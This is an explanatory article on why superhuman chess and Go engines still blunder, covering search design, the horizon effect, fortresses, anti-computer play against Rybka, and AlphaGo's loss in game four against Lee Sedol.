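# Characteristic errors of superhuman game-playing engines

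## How does a game engine choose a move, and what counts as a mistake?

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go. The strongest engines are superhuman, meaning they reliably beat the best human players in ordinary play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and free programs on a home computer now play far better than Deep Blue did. Engines took longer to beat top players at Go, an East Asian board game with many more possible positions than chess. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one in March 2016.

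Superhuman engines still throw away won games. Some of their mistakes look absurd to an amateur, while others can be shown only by a stronger engine or an exact solution of the position. Chess and Go are good games for studying these mistakes because the rules determine who won and anyone can replay the moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose Go partly to test whether an engine that is strong on average is also reliable in the worst case. They expected KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine, to be unusually hard to exploit because it was so far above human level, but their attack beat it in more than 97% of games.

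Most engine errors come from how the program chooses its moves. Nearly all strong programs use one of two designs, and each tends to produce different kinds of errors.

### Minimax search with alpha-beta pruning

The legal moves from a position, the replies to each of them, the replies to those and so on form a tree. A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game could mark each finished game as a win, draw or loss for White and work backwards, taking the best result for White wherever White is to move and the worst wherever Black is. The result this gives for the original position is its *minimax value*, the outcome if both sides play perfectly. No computer can do this for chess or Go from the opening, so an engine looks ahead a limited number of plies (a ply is one move by one player). It then applies an *evaluation*, an estimate of who stands better, to the positions where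 it stops, and works backwards from these estimates as if they were results.

Alpha-beta pruning lets an engine search fewer positions without changing the result. Suppose White has two candidate moves, and the engine has established that the first keeps White a pawn ahead against any reply. It then searches the second and immediately finds a reply that wins a knight for Black. Black may have even better replies, but the engine can skip the rest of that branch because White already has a better move.

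*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a free chess engine that won the 2016 computer championship, evaluated positions. It used a weighted sum of handwritten features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Because such a sum means little in the middle of an exchange of pieces, the engine first resolved pending captures and checks in a small extra search. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) explains that version 12 added a small neural network trained to predict the output of the old evaluation after a search of moderate depth. In version 16.1, the Stockfish developers removed the handcrafted evaluation but kept the alpha-beta search.

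Alpha-beta alone does not reach the depths at which Stockfish plays, so the engine also makes cuts that can be wrong. It drops some branches that look hopeless, sorts the moves by promise, and searches those late in the list less deeply (late move reduction). A reported depth of 30 plies therefore does not mean that the engine has examined every line 30 plies long. Maharaj and colleagues showed the effect with Plaskett's puzzle, a chess problem that a room of grandmasters could not solve in 1987 until Mikhail Tal did. In the corrected version White can force checkmate in 30 plies, but the solution includes a bishop check that gives up a knight when White is already behind in material. Stockfish 14 detected the mate only at a reported depth of 37, after about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. The sorting probably caused the delay, since other moves leave White with more material and push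 the sacrifice towards the end of the list. The engine corrects such an oversight given enough time, but in a game it has to move before then. It can also misjudge a position because of something just past its last ply, which is called the horizon effect.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo and its successors work differently. The most important successors are AlphaZero, DeepMind's general program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi; KataGo, which David Wu wrote for Go; and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source attempt to reproduce AlphaZero. Each uses neural networks for two jobs. A *policy network* assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, which helps guide the engine's search. A *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a position, or the expected result. In AlphaZero and KataGo, the two are separate outputs of a single network.

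The search builds its tree one position at a time. It starts at the current position and chooses a move at every step until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, evaluates it with the network, and updates the average evaluation of every position along the path. Then it starts again from the current position. The number of positions examined this way before a move is the number of *visits*, the usual measure of how much an engine searches. When the visits run out, an engine in match play chooses the move that received the most visits.

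Everything turns on how the walk chooses its next step. At each position the search takes the move c with the highest score on this rule, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, states for KataGo:

$$\text{score}(c) = V(c) + k \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(c)}$$

V(c) is the average value, for the player to move, of the positions the search has examined after move c. The rest is a bonus for exploring. P(c), called the prior, is the probability that the policy network gave the move. N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and n(c) is the number of visits to c. The constant k, which Wu sets at 1.1, controls the weight of exploring against exploiting. The search therefore tries moves with a high prior early, but a move's bonus shrinks as its visits accumulate, so further visits depend increasingly on its average value.

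The search can take a very long time to try a move with a tiny prior, because the bonus for an untried move is k·P(c)·√N, which grows only with the square root of the visits to the position. With Wu's constant, and on a scale where a certain loss is −1 and a certain win +1, the bonus for a move with a prior of 1% reaches 0.1 after about 83 visits. For a move with a prior of 0.1%, it takes about 8,300 visits, a hundred times as many.

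Leela Chess Zero failed in this way on Plaskett's puzzle. Its policy network gave the winning knight check a prior of 7.4% and a capture on another square 15.8%. Maharaj and colleagues let the engine search 60 million positions, but it used 92.5% of them on the capture and never found the mate. When they played the first move for it, it found the rest after 5.5 million positions, where Stockfish needed around 500 million. The policy network makes this design strong by guiding the search, but it can also guide the search away from the best move.

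The two designs also handle evaluation errors differently. Silver and colleagues point out that minimax always takes the extreme value, so it carries the largest misjudgement in the tree up to the root, while errors can cancel in an average over many positions. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the 2016 Stockfish, although it searched 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Averaging helps only if the errors fall in different directions. If the value network misjudges a whole type of position in the same way, the average will be wrong too, and more visits to such positions do little to correct it.

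So it matters how the networks are trained. The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol first learned from records of human games. AlphaZero and KataGo start from random play and learn by *self-play*, in which the program plays both sides. The value output learns to predict who won each game, and the policy output learns to match how the search distributed its visits among the moves. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, and KataGo's main run took 4.2 million games of Go. As the policy improves, so does the search, which then produces better training data for the policy.

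Self-play's weakness is that the program studies only the positions its own play reaches. KataGo adds random noise to the priors during training to give unexpected moves a chance, but Wu noticed that the search might give even a good unexpected move a poor first evaluation, then drop it and learn nothing. He responded by making the search visit such moves a minimum number of times. Wang and colleagues cautiously conclude that self-play tends to find the weaknesses that are easy to find, so any that remain should be hard to discover.

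### The rules of Go in brief

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones.

An *eye* is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent may not play there unless the move captures something, because the new stone would have no liberty. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that cannot make two eyes, connect to a safe group or capture its attackers is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. The *ko* rule stops two players from capturing and recapturing a single stone forever. It forbids the immediate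 recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first make a threat elsewhere and hope that the opponent answers it.

A player may also *pass*, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that most engines use, each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround; the surrounded area is *territory*. White moves second and receives compensation called *komi*, typically 7.5 points, with the half point preventing ties. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The standard rules for computer play omit this step and score the board as it stands, so a stone that every human would call dead can still stop the area around it from counting as territory.

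### What makes a move a mistake

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines an error as a move that worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, turning a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. This is an *outcome-changing error*, where "outcome" means the result under perfect play from there on. The actual result may differ, so an engine can turn a win into a draw and still win because its opponent then errs, and neither error shows in the final score. A player in a lost position cannot make an outcome-changing error, because the minimax value cannot get any worse.

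People often confuse outcome-changing errors with two other kinds of move. The first is a move that looks wrong. The bishop check in Plaskett's puzzle gives away a piece in a position that already looks bad, but it is the only way to win. Natural-looking moves, meanwhile, can ruin a game. Anderson and colleagues studied chess endings with at most six pieces and found that even the best players make outcome-changing errors at a nontrivial rate. The second is a *slack move*, which gives up points or material without changing who wins. A Go player who leads by 20.5 points and gives up five of them through excessive caution still wins by 15.5. Go engines play slack moves freely once a game seems decided. Whether to call these moves mistakes is partly a matter of taste.

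This definition is hard to apply because nobody knows the minimax value of most positions. In chess, a database called a *tablebase* gives the exact result of every position with few pieces, currently up to seven. Programmers build one by working backwards from positions where the game is over, so it contains no estimates. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used tablebases to count Leela Chess Zero's wrong decisions in endings with three and four pieces, both for the policy network alone and for the full search. In Go, exact solutions exist only for specially structured endgame positions.

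Everywhere else, we have to judge a move with a stronger engine, or with the same engine using far more visits. This gives evidence of a mistake, but not proof. Anderson and colleagues warn that an engine may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result, and an engine with the same training may share the *blind spot* of the one being judged, a type of position that an engine misjudges again and again. We can sometimes find errors without a stronger engine or a longer search. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests Leela Chess Zero on 400,000 positions by comparing pairs of evaluations that should logically agree, such as those of a position and its mirror image, or of the positions before and after a forced move. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. This method finds bad evaluations, which do not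 always lead to bad moves.

### Visible and hidden errors

An outcome-changing error is *visible* if a competent human can recognise it without help from a stronger engine, and *hidden* if only a stronger engine or an exact solution reveals it. The distinction depends on the observer, since a professional may recognise a mistake in a move that a club player finds sensible. Anyone claiming that humans can see an engine's errors therefore has to specify which humans.

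Whether a person can recognize an engine's mistake also changes as the game goes on. Suppose a Go engine lets a large group run short of liberties. A strong player who counts them may see the danger twenty moves ahead, while a beginner sees it when the stones come off the board. By then everyone can see the loss, but they may not be able to identify the move that caused it, which could have been played much earlier. A person could have stopped the engine only by recognizing the mistake before the opponent punished it, though recognizing it afterwards is enough to learn from the game. If the opponent never finds the punishment, a spectator who relies on seeing it will miss the mistake.

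### Two senses of "adversarial"

In work on game engines, "adversarial" refers to the opponent. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who plays against the engine, makes only legal moves and tries to win. The attacker may run the engine's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Under these assumptions they train *adversarial policies*, players trained only to beat one particular engine. Such players are often weak against other opponents, and theirs lose to human amateurs.

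The word can also describe a system that works against the person watching it, such as one that makes a bad proposal look good so that a reviewer will approve it. The engines discussed here never do this. AlphaZero's training rewards correct predictions of game results and of the search's own choices, and no part of it depends on what a spectator believes. These engines also don't normally try to fool the opponent, since minimax assumes the best reply and self-play assumes an opponent just like the engine. The estimate on the screen comes from the same search that picks the move, so when the estimate is badly wrong, the engine is acting on that same error.

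## Why do chess engines miss what lies just past their search depth?

An engine that stops searching after a fixed number of plies scores the final position as if nothing more would happen. Suppose a program looks one ply ahead, and its queen can take a rook that a pawn defends. On the usual count (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), the capture gains five points, but the pawn takes the queen on the next ply, which the program does not search. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this failure the *horizon effect*. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he traced it to an interaction between the rule that ends the search and the evaluation that scores the final position. A threat that the evaluation cannot detect in that position has no influence on the engine's choice of move.

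Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives the fullest account of this effect and divides it into a negative and a positive form. In the negative form, a program facing an unavoidable loss plays moves that only delay it, until the loss falls outside the search. Pointless checks and sacrifices of smaller pieces are effective delays because the opponent usually has to answer them. In the positive form, the program takes a gain within its search depth when waiting would have brought a bigger one.

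### The trapped bishop

One of Berliner's positions shows the negative form of the horizon effect. White's bishop stands on a4, where a black pawn on b5 attacks it. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black attacks it with a second pawn by playing to c4, and the bishop has no safe square. White can get at most a pawn for it. Discussing this position in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) remarks that any human player can see immediately that the bishop is lost.

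The next example uses a program that searches three plies and then plays out any remaining captures, as the better programs of the time did. The scores below are the points White gains or loses.

| White's first move | Continuation | Score at 3 plies | Score at 5 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 | 1...c4 2.Bxc4 bxc4 | −2 | −2 |
| 1.e5 | 1...dxe5 2.Bb3 c4 3.Bxc4 bxc4 | −1 | −3 |

The move 1.e5 gives away a pawn but attacks a black knight, so Black does better to take the pawn than the bishop. White then retreats the bishop, which is the last of the three plies. Black has no good capture there, so the line scores −1, and a three-ply program plays 1.e5 because that looks better than losing the bishop. Two plies later ...c4 traps the bishop anyway, and White has also lost a pawn. A five-ply search includes this loss, so a five-ply program rejects 1.e5.

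After 1...dxe5 the program searches three plies from the new position, and the threat to the bishop reappears. It can delay the loss again by giving up a rook for a black bishop (2.Rxd7 Nxd7) and retreating its own bishop on the last ply. On this crude count that line scores −3, the same as losing the bishop for a pawn, so a small positional bonus would decide between them. Berliner expected programs to give up the rook. The bishop then falls anyway, and White has lost five points instead of the two it would have lost to the original threat. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

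Berliner's clearest example of the positive horizon effect is an ending in which White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn two steps from promotion, and Black has a knight. A three-ply search finds that pushing the pawn wins the knight, because Black must give it up to stop a new queen. White then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is very hard. White could instead have moved the bishop to d4 in two moves that Black cannot prevent, and then promoted the pawn without letting Black trade the knight for it. Pushing the pawn at once is a slack move, but the position is still won. Many club players would avoid it because that checkmate is known to be difficult, but people also use their advantages too soon. Berliner cites the human rule against opening a file before you are ready to use it, and adds that good players sometimes misjudge when they are ready.

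### Quiescence search, extensions and selective search

*Quiescence search* plays out the captures at the end of each line, which prevents the queen blunder. It also improves the scoring of 1.Bb3 in the example. Without it, a three-ply search stops after 2.Bxc4 and counts White a pawn ahead. But quiescence search still misses the trap after 1.e5, because ...c4 is not a capture. A programmer can make it examine some quiet threats too, but if it examined every move, it would just extend the main search and need its own stopping point.

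*Search extensions* look further along selected lines. Berliner describes one that Richard Greenblatt used in his chess program in 1967. Whenever the search found a new best line, the program followed that line for another two plies to check that the advantage was still there. This would expose 1.e5, because the two extra plies include ...c4. It would not expose a threat that takes two quiet moves to carry out. Another common extension searches further after a check, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists it among the standard measures against the horizon effect. The same page quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 still called such delaying moves "an unresolved defect of chess programs."

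Berliner thought that searching deeper would never be enough. He wanted a program to examine only a few relevant moves in each position, follow them as far as they led, and apply the same rules near the end of a line as at the start. In support, he cited a combination that a former world champion had played while facing twenty opponents at once. It begins with a queen sacrifice and ends in checkmate 19 plies later, at a time when the best programs searched about five. Berliner believed that 99% of chess masters would solve it, along with a high percentage of players in the two classes below master.

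His own program, CAPS-II, regularly searched to ten plies, but it failed some problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved. Other programs had the same problem. According to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search*, the program Blitz at first discarded some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. Its programmers could drop the practice once Blitz ran on a Cray supercomputer.

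Faster hardware and better search eventually removed the crudest of these errors. Friedel describes a position from 1983 in which Black's rook is lost but Black's pawns win easily without it. Many chess computers of the day gave up four pawns in a row to postpone the loss of the rook, and ended in a draw. A casual player could see the mistake. In 2020 Friedel reported that current programs find a forced mate in this position within a second or two.

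People could also exploit this weakness. In another 1983 position, White could capture a knight but would then lose the game. Friedel played White against a popular chess computer, the CC Sensory 9, set to a low level, and left the knight alone. The computer's search kept finding that the knight was in danger, so it gave away two pawns to postpone the capture, even though Friedel had just passed up the chance to take it, and the game ended in a draw.

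### Pruning and Plaskett's puzzle

Modern alpha-beta engines create new horizons by searching less deeply in lines that look bad at first. *Futility pruning*, for example, abandons a position whose evaluation is far below what the player can already get elsewhere, as is often the case after a sacrifice. Maharaj and colleagues explain that the engine applies each such cut only up to a set depth, so a deeper search eventually restores the discarded line. A deep enough search also overcomes the effect of late move reductions.

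Plaskett's puzzle shows how abruptly a deeper search can correct an engine's evaluation. In the original version Black can escape the checkmate, although White still wins. At a reported depth of 30 plies, Stockfish 14 scored this position as 2.84 pawns better for Black and did not rank the winning knight check among its five best moves. At depth 39 it scored the check at 3.99 pawns in White's favour, or a winning chance of about 91%, and every other move as clearly worse for White. A user who stopped the engine after about a minute would have seen no sign of the error.

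Leela Chess Zero never found the checkmate and still scored the winning move at −5.60 when its search ended. Because the two engines run on different hardware, Maharaj and colleagues asked whether the comparison was fair. From the engines' speeds in a major computer tournament, they estimated that Leela had received 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish. They attribute Leela's failure to the low prior for the winning check and to the puzzle itself. A line that gives up material in a losing position gains no value until the search reaches the checkmate at its end, and until then every visit to the right move lowers its average.

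This puzzle shows that a very large search can miss a forced win by spending nearly all its effort on other lines. One puzzle cannot show which design makes more mistakes, and Leela is the stronger of the two in other kinds of position. By the usual test the miss is a hidden error, because a club player would not have noticed it when even grandmasters had failed to solve the puzzle. It took a composer who already had the solution in mind to expose it.

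### Fortresses, where depth does not help

In all the cases so far, the engine would have been right if it had looked further. Looking further helps less with a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through, even with a large advantage in material. Suppose Black is nine points ahead but can only shuffle pieces behind a wall of pawns. Black is still nine points ahead after 10, 30 or 60 plies, so a search that counts material returns about the same score at each depth. The score changes only when the search reaches the draw under the *fifty-move rule*, 100 plies away. The rule makes the game a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

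The best-known example appeared in March 2017, when the Penrose Institute, newly founded by the mathematician Roger Penrose, published a position meant to defeat computers but not people. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The pawns lock in Black's king, queen and rooks, and the bishops all move on dark squares. Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020) explains that the bishops can neither free the other pieces nor checkmate the white king. It quotes Penrose's explanation that Black can keep the bishops together so that the white king cannot capture them, and the fifty-move rule then makes the game a draw. White draws by moving the king around on the light squares.

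ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that, in a drawn position, the engine Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5.01 Pro put Black 24.91 pawns ahead after a search to 34 plies. With two of the bishops removed, Fritz 13 found the draw in seconds. ChessBase expected average players to solve the puzzle easily and was unimpressed by the claim that it reveals something about human consciousness. Its main objection was that the engines would draw the position anyway. An engine playing White only needs to keep moving its king, and it does so even though it evaluates its position as hopelessly lost. An ordinary player can see that this evaluation is badly wrong, but the error doesn't change the result.

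Programmers have little reason to make engines recognise fortresses. One contributor to the programmers' forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* noted that a simple check would show that only Black's bishops can ever move, and that a computer could then solve three bishops against a king exactly in about a tenth of a second. But the check would take time in every position, and almost no positions contain a fortress. Another contributor argued that engines usually hold a fortress without recognising it, because most moves that break it lose quickly. Recognition would help only when an engine could still steer towards a fortress or away from one.

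In such cases the evaluation error does cost games. Friedel (2017), in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, gives a position in which White is far behind and can draw only by also giving up a bishop. The sacrifice lets White advance five pawns with gain of time until they seal the board. According to Friedel, people can find this, while engines choose another move and lose, though he does not name the versions he tried. Finding the sacrifice takes some imagination, but once the pawns are in place, a club player can see that nothing can get through.

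The largest of these tests appears in *Diversifying AI* (2023), by Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They collected 53 fortresses, blocked positions and variations on Penrose's idea, and checked whether an engine's evaluation after a search came close to the true result. With two minutes per position, Stockfish 8 (2016) was right on 30% of them, Stockfish 15 (2022) on 42%, a full-strength AlphaZero on 41%, and Crystal 4.1, an engine derived from Stockfish, on 54%. Six years of development had made Stockfish far stronger in ordinary games but only modestly better on these positions. The test measures evaluations, not moves, and its positions are deliberately awkward, some with more bishops than a normal game could produce.

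A neural network can represent a fortress, but ordinary self-play hardly ever reaches such positions, so the network learns little about them. Zahavy and colleagues trained a smaller AlphaZero that got under 4% of the test positions right. When they let it start self-play games from those positions, without giving it the answers, it got 96%. A version that practised on most of the set, but not on the best-known Penrose position or its variations, got only 12% of those right.

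Fortresses also arise in games between engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela, running a newer type of network, built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored itself seven pawns ahead. For more than 100 moves, its score stayed above three pawns, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%. The paper's team trained Leela's network and picked the example, and the paper doesn't give Stockfish's version number. If Leela was lost earlier, Stockfish made a mistake that gave up the win, but with so many pieces left nobody can prove which move it was. A person looking at the blocked board might well have recognized the draw long before Stockfish's score fell.

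Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked on the Deep Blue team, suggested to Friedel roughly that an engine should call a position drawn if several of the best moves have exactly the same evaluation and it stays stable. A reader of the article replied with a 1981 composition by Paul Lamford in which White seems to be stuck behind a wall but can break through. An engine following Illescas's rule would score it as a draw, and so would most people. Another reader guessed that false fortresses are much more common than real ones, in which case an engine that always expects to win is wrong less often than a human who trusts the look of the position. Nobody seems to have counted how common each kind is, but the objection is reasonable, and it means that a club player who sees a fortress should not be too sure of it either.

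### Closing the position against Rybka

*Anti-computer tactics* are ways of playing that target a program's weaknesses, even if they would be poor against a person. Against alpha-beta engines, the usual advice was to avoid sharp exchanges, keep the position closed and prepare a plan too slow to fall within the search depth. Setting short traps was pointless because engines calculate those best. These tactics had mixed results. Garry Kasparov opened a game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue with an unusual first move, to take the machine away from its stored openings, and he lost the match.

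The most extreme success came in 2008, when the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game with three minutes per player. Copeland, who watched such games live but admits that his memory is a little shaky, describes it in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns had locked the whole board. Then he gave up both rooks for lesser pieces, which raised Rybka's evaluation of its own position without giving it any way through. As the fifty-move rule approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to avoid the draw, which Copeland calls a serious error. Rybka was very short of time by then, and it missed a chance to build a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops as a joke, and checkmated Rybka on move 271.

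The pawn push follows the same logic as the trapped bishop. Suppose an engine scores itself four points ahead, and the draw, worth zero, comes within its search depth. A pawn push that loses a point delays the draw and still appears to leave the engine three points ahead, because the search ends before the opponent can exploit the opened position. The engine therefore chooses the push. A club player would have seen that the position was blocked and that Black's missing rooks hardly mattered, so the error was unusually easy to spot. Copeland recalls other masters drawing against the same engine by closing the position, and notes that the program repeated its mistakes from game to game because it could not learn from them.

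Later engines reportedly no longer make this mistake. The only evidence is a comment in a 2017 forum thread, *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers*, but it fits the general improvement in engines since Rybka. Playing against engines that use Monte Carlo tree search calls for nearly the opposite approach. They handle slow, strategic play well and are more likely to go wrong where a single precise line refutes everything else, as Leela did with Plaskett's puzzle.

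## What went wrong for AlphaGo in game four against Lee Sedol?

The most famous mistake by an engine that uses Monte Carlo tree search came in Seoul on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first three games of its five-game match against Lee Sedol and was ahead in the fourth when Lee played an unexpected move. AlphaGo answered badly and lost. The program did not lack computing power. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, it used about as much hardware as in its 5–0 win over the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 (1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs).

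### The game

AlphaGo played Black and Lee played White. Lee took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large framework of stones at the top of the board, then invaded it. Michael Redmond, who gave the English commentary for DeepMind, is a professional of 9 dan, the highest rank. He said that Lee had been trying the same strategy since game two and that it had not worked until game four (Garlock 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*).

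At move 77, Lee seemed to be losing again. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* puts AlphaGo's lead at about ten points, and White's stones in the centre looked sealed in. Lee then played move 78 at L11. (The letter gives the column, counting from the left and skipping I, and the number gives the row, counting from the bottom.) Go players call this move a *wedge* because it went between two black stones, on K11 and M11. The new stone had two liberties, L12 above and L10 below.

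Black's best reply to Lee's wedge was L10, which takes away one of the white stone's two liberties and threatens to capture it. AlphaGo instead played K10, directly below its own stone on K11, which left both liberties open. White's centre group eventually broke out, and AlphaGo's play then deteriorated badly, according to *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), a Go forum post from the day of the game.

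The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that the program "got confused on move 87". He then clarified that it made the mistake at move 79 and registered it only by move 87. He explained that he was referring only to the output of the value network, which was around 70% for AlphaGo at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that made no sense to anyone, and it resigned after move 180.

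AlphaGo chose the wrong reply at move 79 and, for the next several moves, still estimated that it was winning. It searched the position again for moves 81, 83 and 85 without its estimate collapsing. An explanation of the loss has to account for both the bad reply and the delay before the estimate fell.

### One chance in ten thousand

The usual explanation starts from an estimate, published after the match by DeepMind's owner, Google, that move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The estimate reportedly came from AlphaGo's policy network, which first learned from 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs. It therefore mostly measures how rarely a strong human would play the move, not how good the move is.

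It matters because a move's prior helps decide how many visits it gets. Since the search always takes the move with the highest score, the scores of the moves it keeps trying stay roughly level. If two moves a and b have the same average value, level scores mean equal exploration bonuses:

$$\frac{P(a)}{1+n(a)} = \frac{P(b)}{1+n(b)}$$

When all the moves look equally good, the number of visits n each move gets is proportional to its prior P. In a search of 100,000 visits, a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 then gets about 10. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, posted what he considered Black's strongest answer to the wedge, a line that continues for thirteen moves. Ten visits are too few to reach the end of that line, let alone to try the alternatives along the way.

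The search gives even fewer visits to a move that at first looks slightly worse than its rivals. With KataGo's constant, the bonus for an untried move with this prior makes up a deficit of five percentage points of winning chance only after about 826,000 visits. AlphaGo's constant may have been different, so this figure is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem.

On this account, AlphaGo chose move 77 and the moves before it with almost no examination of the wedge, so it was unprepared when Lee played it. In the forum discussion, where Solomon (*Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*) was one of the main contributors, a British 4-dan amateur explained why that could matter. A Monte Carlo engine can keep the part of its search tree that follows the move its opponent actually plays, so it starts with a lot of analysis if it expected the move and almost none if the move is a surprise.

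AlphaGo examined roughly 60,000 positions a second, and a chart of thinking times posted in the same discussion shows that it spent its usual minute or so on K10, enough for about 3.6 million new positions. If Lee had played an expected reply that held half the visits from an earlier search of the same size, AlphaGo would have inherited another 1.8 million. With the wedge, it inherited a few hundred at most. By this estimate, the surprise reduced AlphaGo's search by about a third, or more if AlphaGo also searched during Lee's thinking time. That is a real handicap, but 3.6 million positions is still a large search.

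A bigger problem with blaming the low prior is that a move's prior affects the search only until someone plays the move. Once Lee's wedge was on the board, every position AlphaGo examined came after it, so the 1 in 10,000 prior no longer limited the search. Google gave the same figure for AlphaGo's own move 37 in game two, so a tiny prior does not stop the search from finding a move that looks good after a few visits.

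The explanation works better for the moves after the wedge. The rule divides visits at every position in the tree, so the shares multiply along a line. Suppose the correct line contains three moves that each have a prior of 1%, its other moves are obvious, and everything looks about equal in value. The line then receives one visit in a million, or about four of AlphaGo's 3.6 million. Each of the three moves has a far higher prior than the wedge, but the search would still barely explore the end of the line. DeepMind does not seem to have published the priors for L10 or the later moves, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

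### Did move 78 work?

Where AlphaGo went wrong depends on whether the wedge was objectively good. If the wedge beats every reply, AlphaGo was already in trouble at move 77, so its mistake came earlier, and overlooking the wedge explains the loss. If L10 refutes the wedge, AlphaGo was still winning after Lee played it, so overlooking it did no damage and the mistake was AlphaGo's response.

On the day of the game, Gu Li, one of the strongest Chinese professionals, reportedly called the move divine, and American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) quotes Redmond calling it "really brilliant". By the next day, after reviewing the game carefully, Redmond was convinced that the move did not work. Members of the DeepMind team had gone over the key points with him but were still trying to understand why AlphaGo had gone wrong.

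Other professionals agreed with Redmond's second opinion. Kim Myungwan (9 dan) found nothing that worked for White after L10, and neither did the Chinese professional Zhang Dongyue when he reviewed the game afterwards. Cho Hyeyeon (9 dan) also wrote that the wedge didn't work. But the refutation is not easy. In An's line, Black's fourth move, counting L10 as the first, must be a quiet defensive one, or White can cut through. One amateur worked out several variations in which White escapes after L10, then saw Zhang's analysis and realised he had missed a Black move that keeps White in difficulty.

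L10 would not have ended the game immediately either. In another line discussed in apetresc's thread, White gives up on the centre, reduces Black's territory at the top by about ten points and gains around fifteen on the right. The site that proposed this line described it as somewhat difficult for White but close enough to play on. Another suggestion was that the wedge would have worked if White had first played G11 and Black had answered.

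Analysis with stronger engines now supports those who doubted move 78. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead after the move, and Go Magic also says that Black was still winning comfortably. KataGo evaluates positions much better than anything available in 2016. In July 2026 the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone handicap. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) quotes him as saying that winning an even game against AI is currently impossible. An engine's evaluation is not a proof, but here it matches what several professionals had worked out by hand.

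Move 78 was still not a mistake, since White was already losing. Lee said at the press conference that he could find no other move and that all the praise puzzled him. Solomon, who had at first called the wedge a kind of trick play, took this back and concluded that it was White's best move and also happened to be the one most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘이세돌 78수’ 대 ‘알파고 37수’* (2026) notes that people in Korea still call it the "divine move".

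### An experiment with Leela Zero

Nobody outside DeepMind can run the version of AlphaGo that played Lee. The nearest substitute is an amateur test with Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine modelled on one of AlphaGo's successors. *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* reports that the engine gave Black a winning chance of over 80% at move 77. When it searched for White's next move, it never tried Lee's wedge in about 5 million playouts (roughly equivalent to visits).

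This looks like strong support for the low-prior explanation, since it shows that this kind of network gives the wedge a low probability even when, like Leela Zero, it learned from self-play and not from human games. But if White is losing whatever he plays, passing over the wedge is not an error.

The tester then put the wedge on the board, played Lee's moves for White and let Leela Zero choose Black's. Even after a million playouts, Leela Zero gave the same replies as AlphaGo, including K10, until move 83. Failure to foresee the wedge can't explain these replies, because the wedge was already on the board. Leela Zero preferred K10 to L10 because of how its network ranked and valued the moves after the wedge, and a million playouts did not correct this.

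At move 83, where AlphaGo had played N8, Leela Zero preferred L15 for the first 1.7 million playouts and then switched to L14. The tester let Leela Zero play both sides from there at 2 million playouts a move, and Black won.

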